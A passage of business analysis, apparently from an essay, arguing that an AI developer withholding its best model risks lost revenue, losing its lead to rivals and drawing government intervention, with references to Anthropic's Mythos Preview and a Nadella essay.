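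Withholding its best model may even leave the developer with fewer computers later. Losing $0.42 billion a month adds up to $5 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter. A rival that sold its best model could spend that money on chips and would also learn from how customers used the model. After a year, the withholding developer's private model might no longer be the best.

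A developer may also not know how far ahead it is, as Anthropic apparently didn't when it announced Mythos Preview. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model can't see its rivals' unreleased ones. If it waits for a rival's release to find out, it may discover that the rival has been holding back something better.

A developer that kept a nine-month lead, competed with its own customers and refused to sell them its best model would give a government several reasons to step in. In an essay that Stratechery quotes, Nadella warned that if only a few models captured all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it." His company has a lot to lose from that outcome. But the US government did act against AT&T and Xerox, and its export controls in June showed how quickly it could act against an AI developer.
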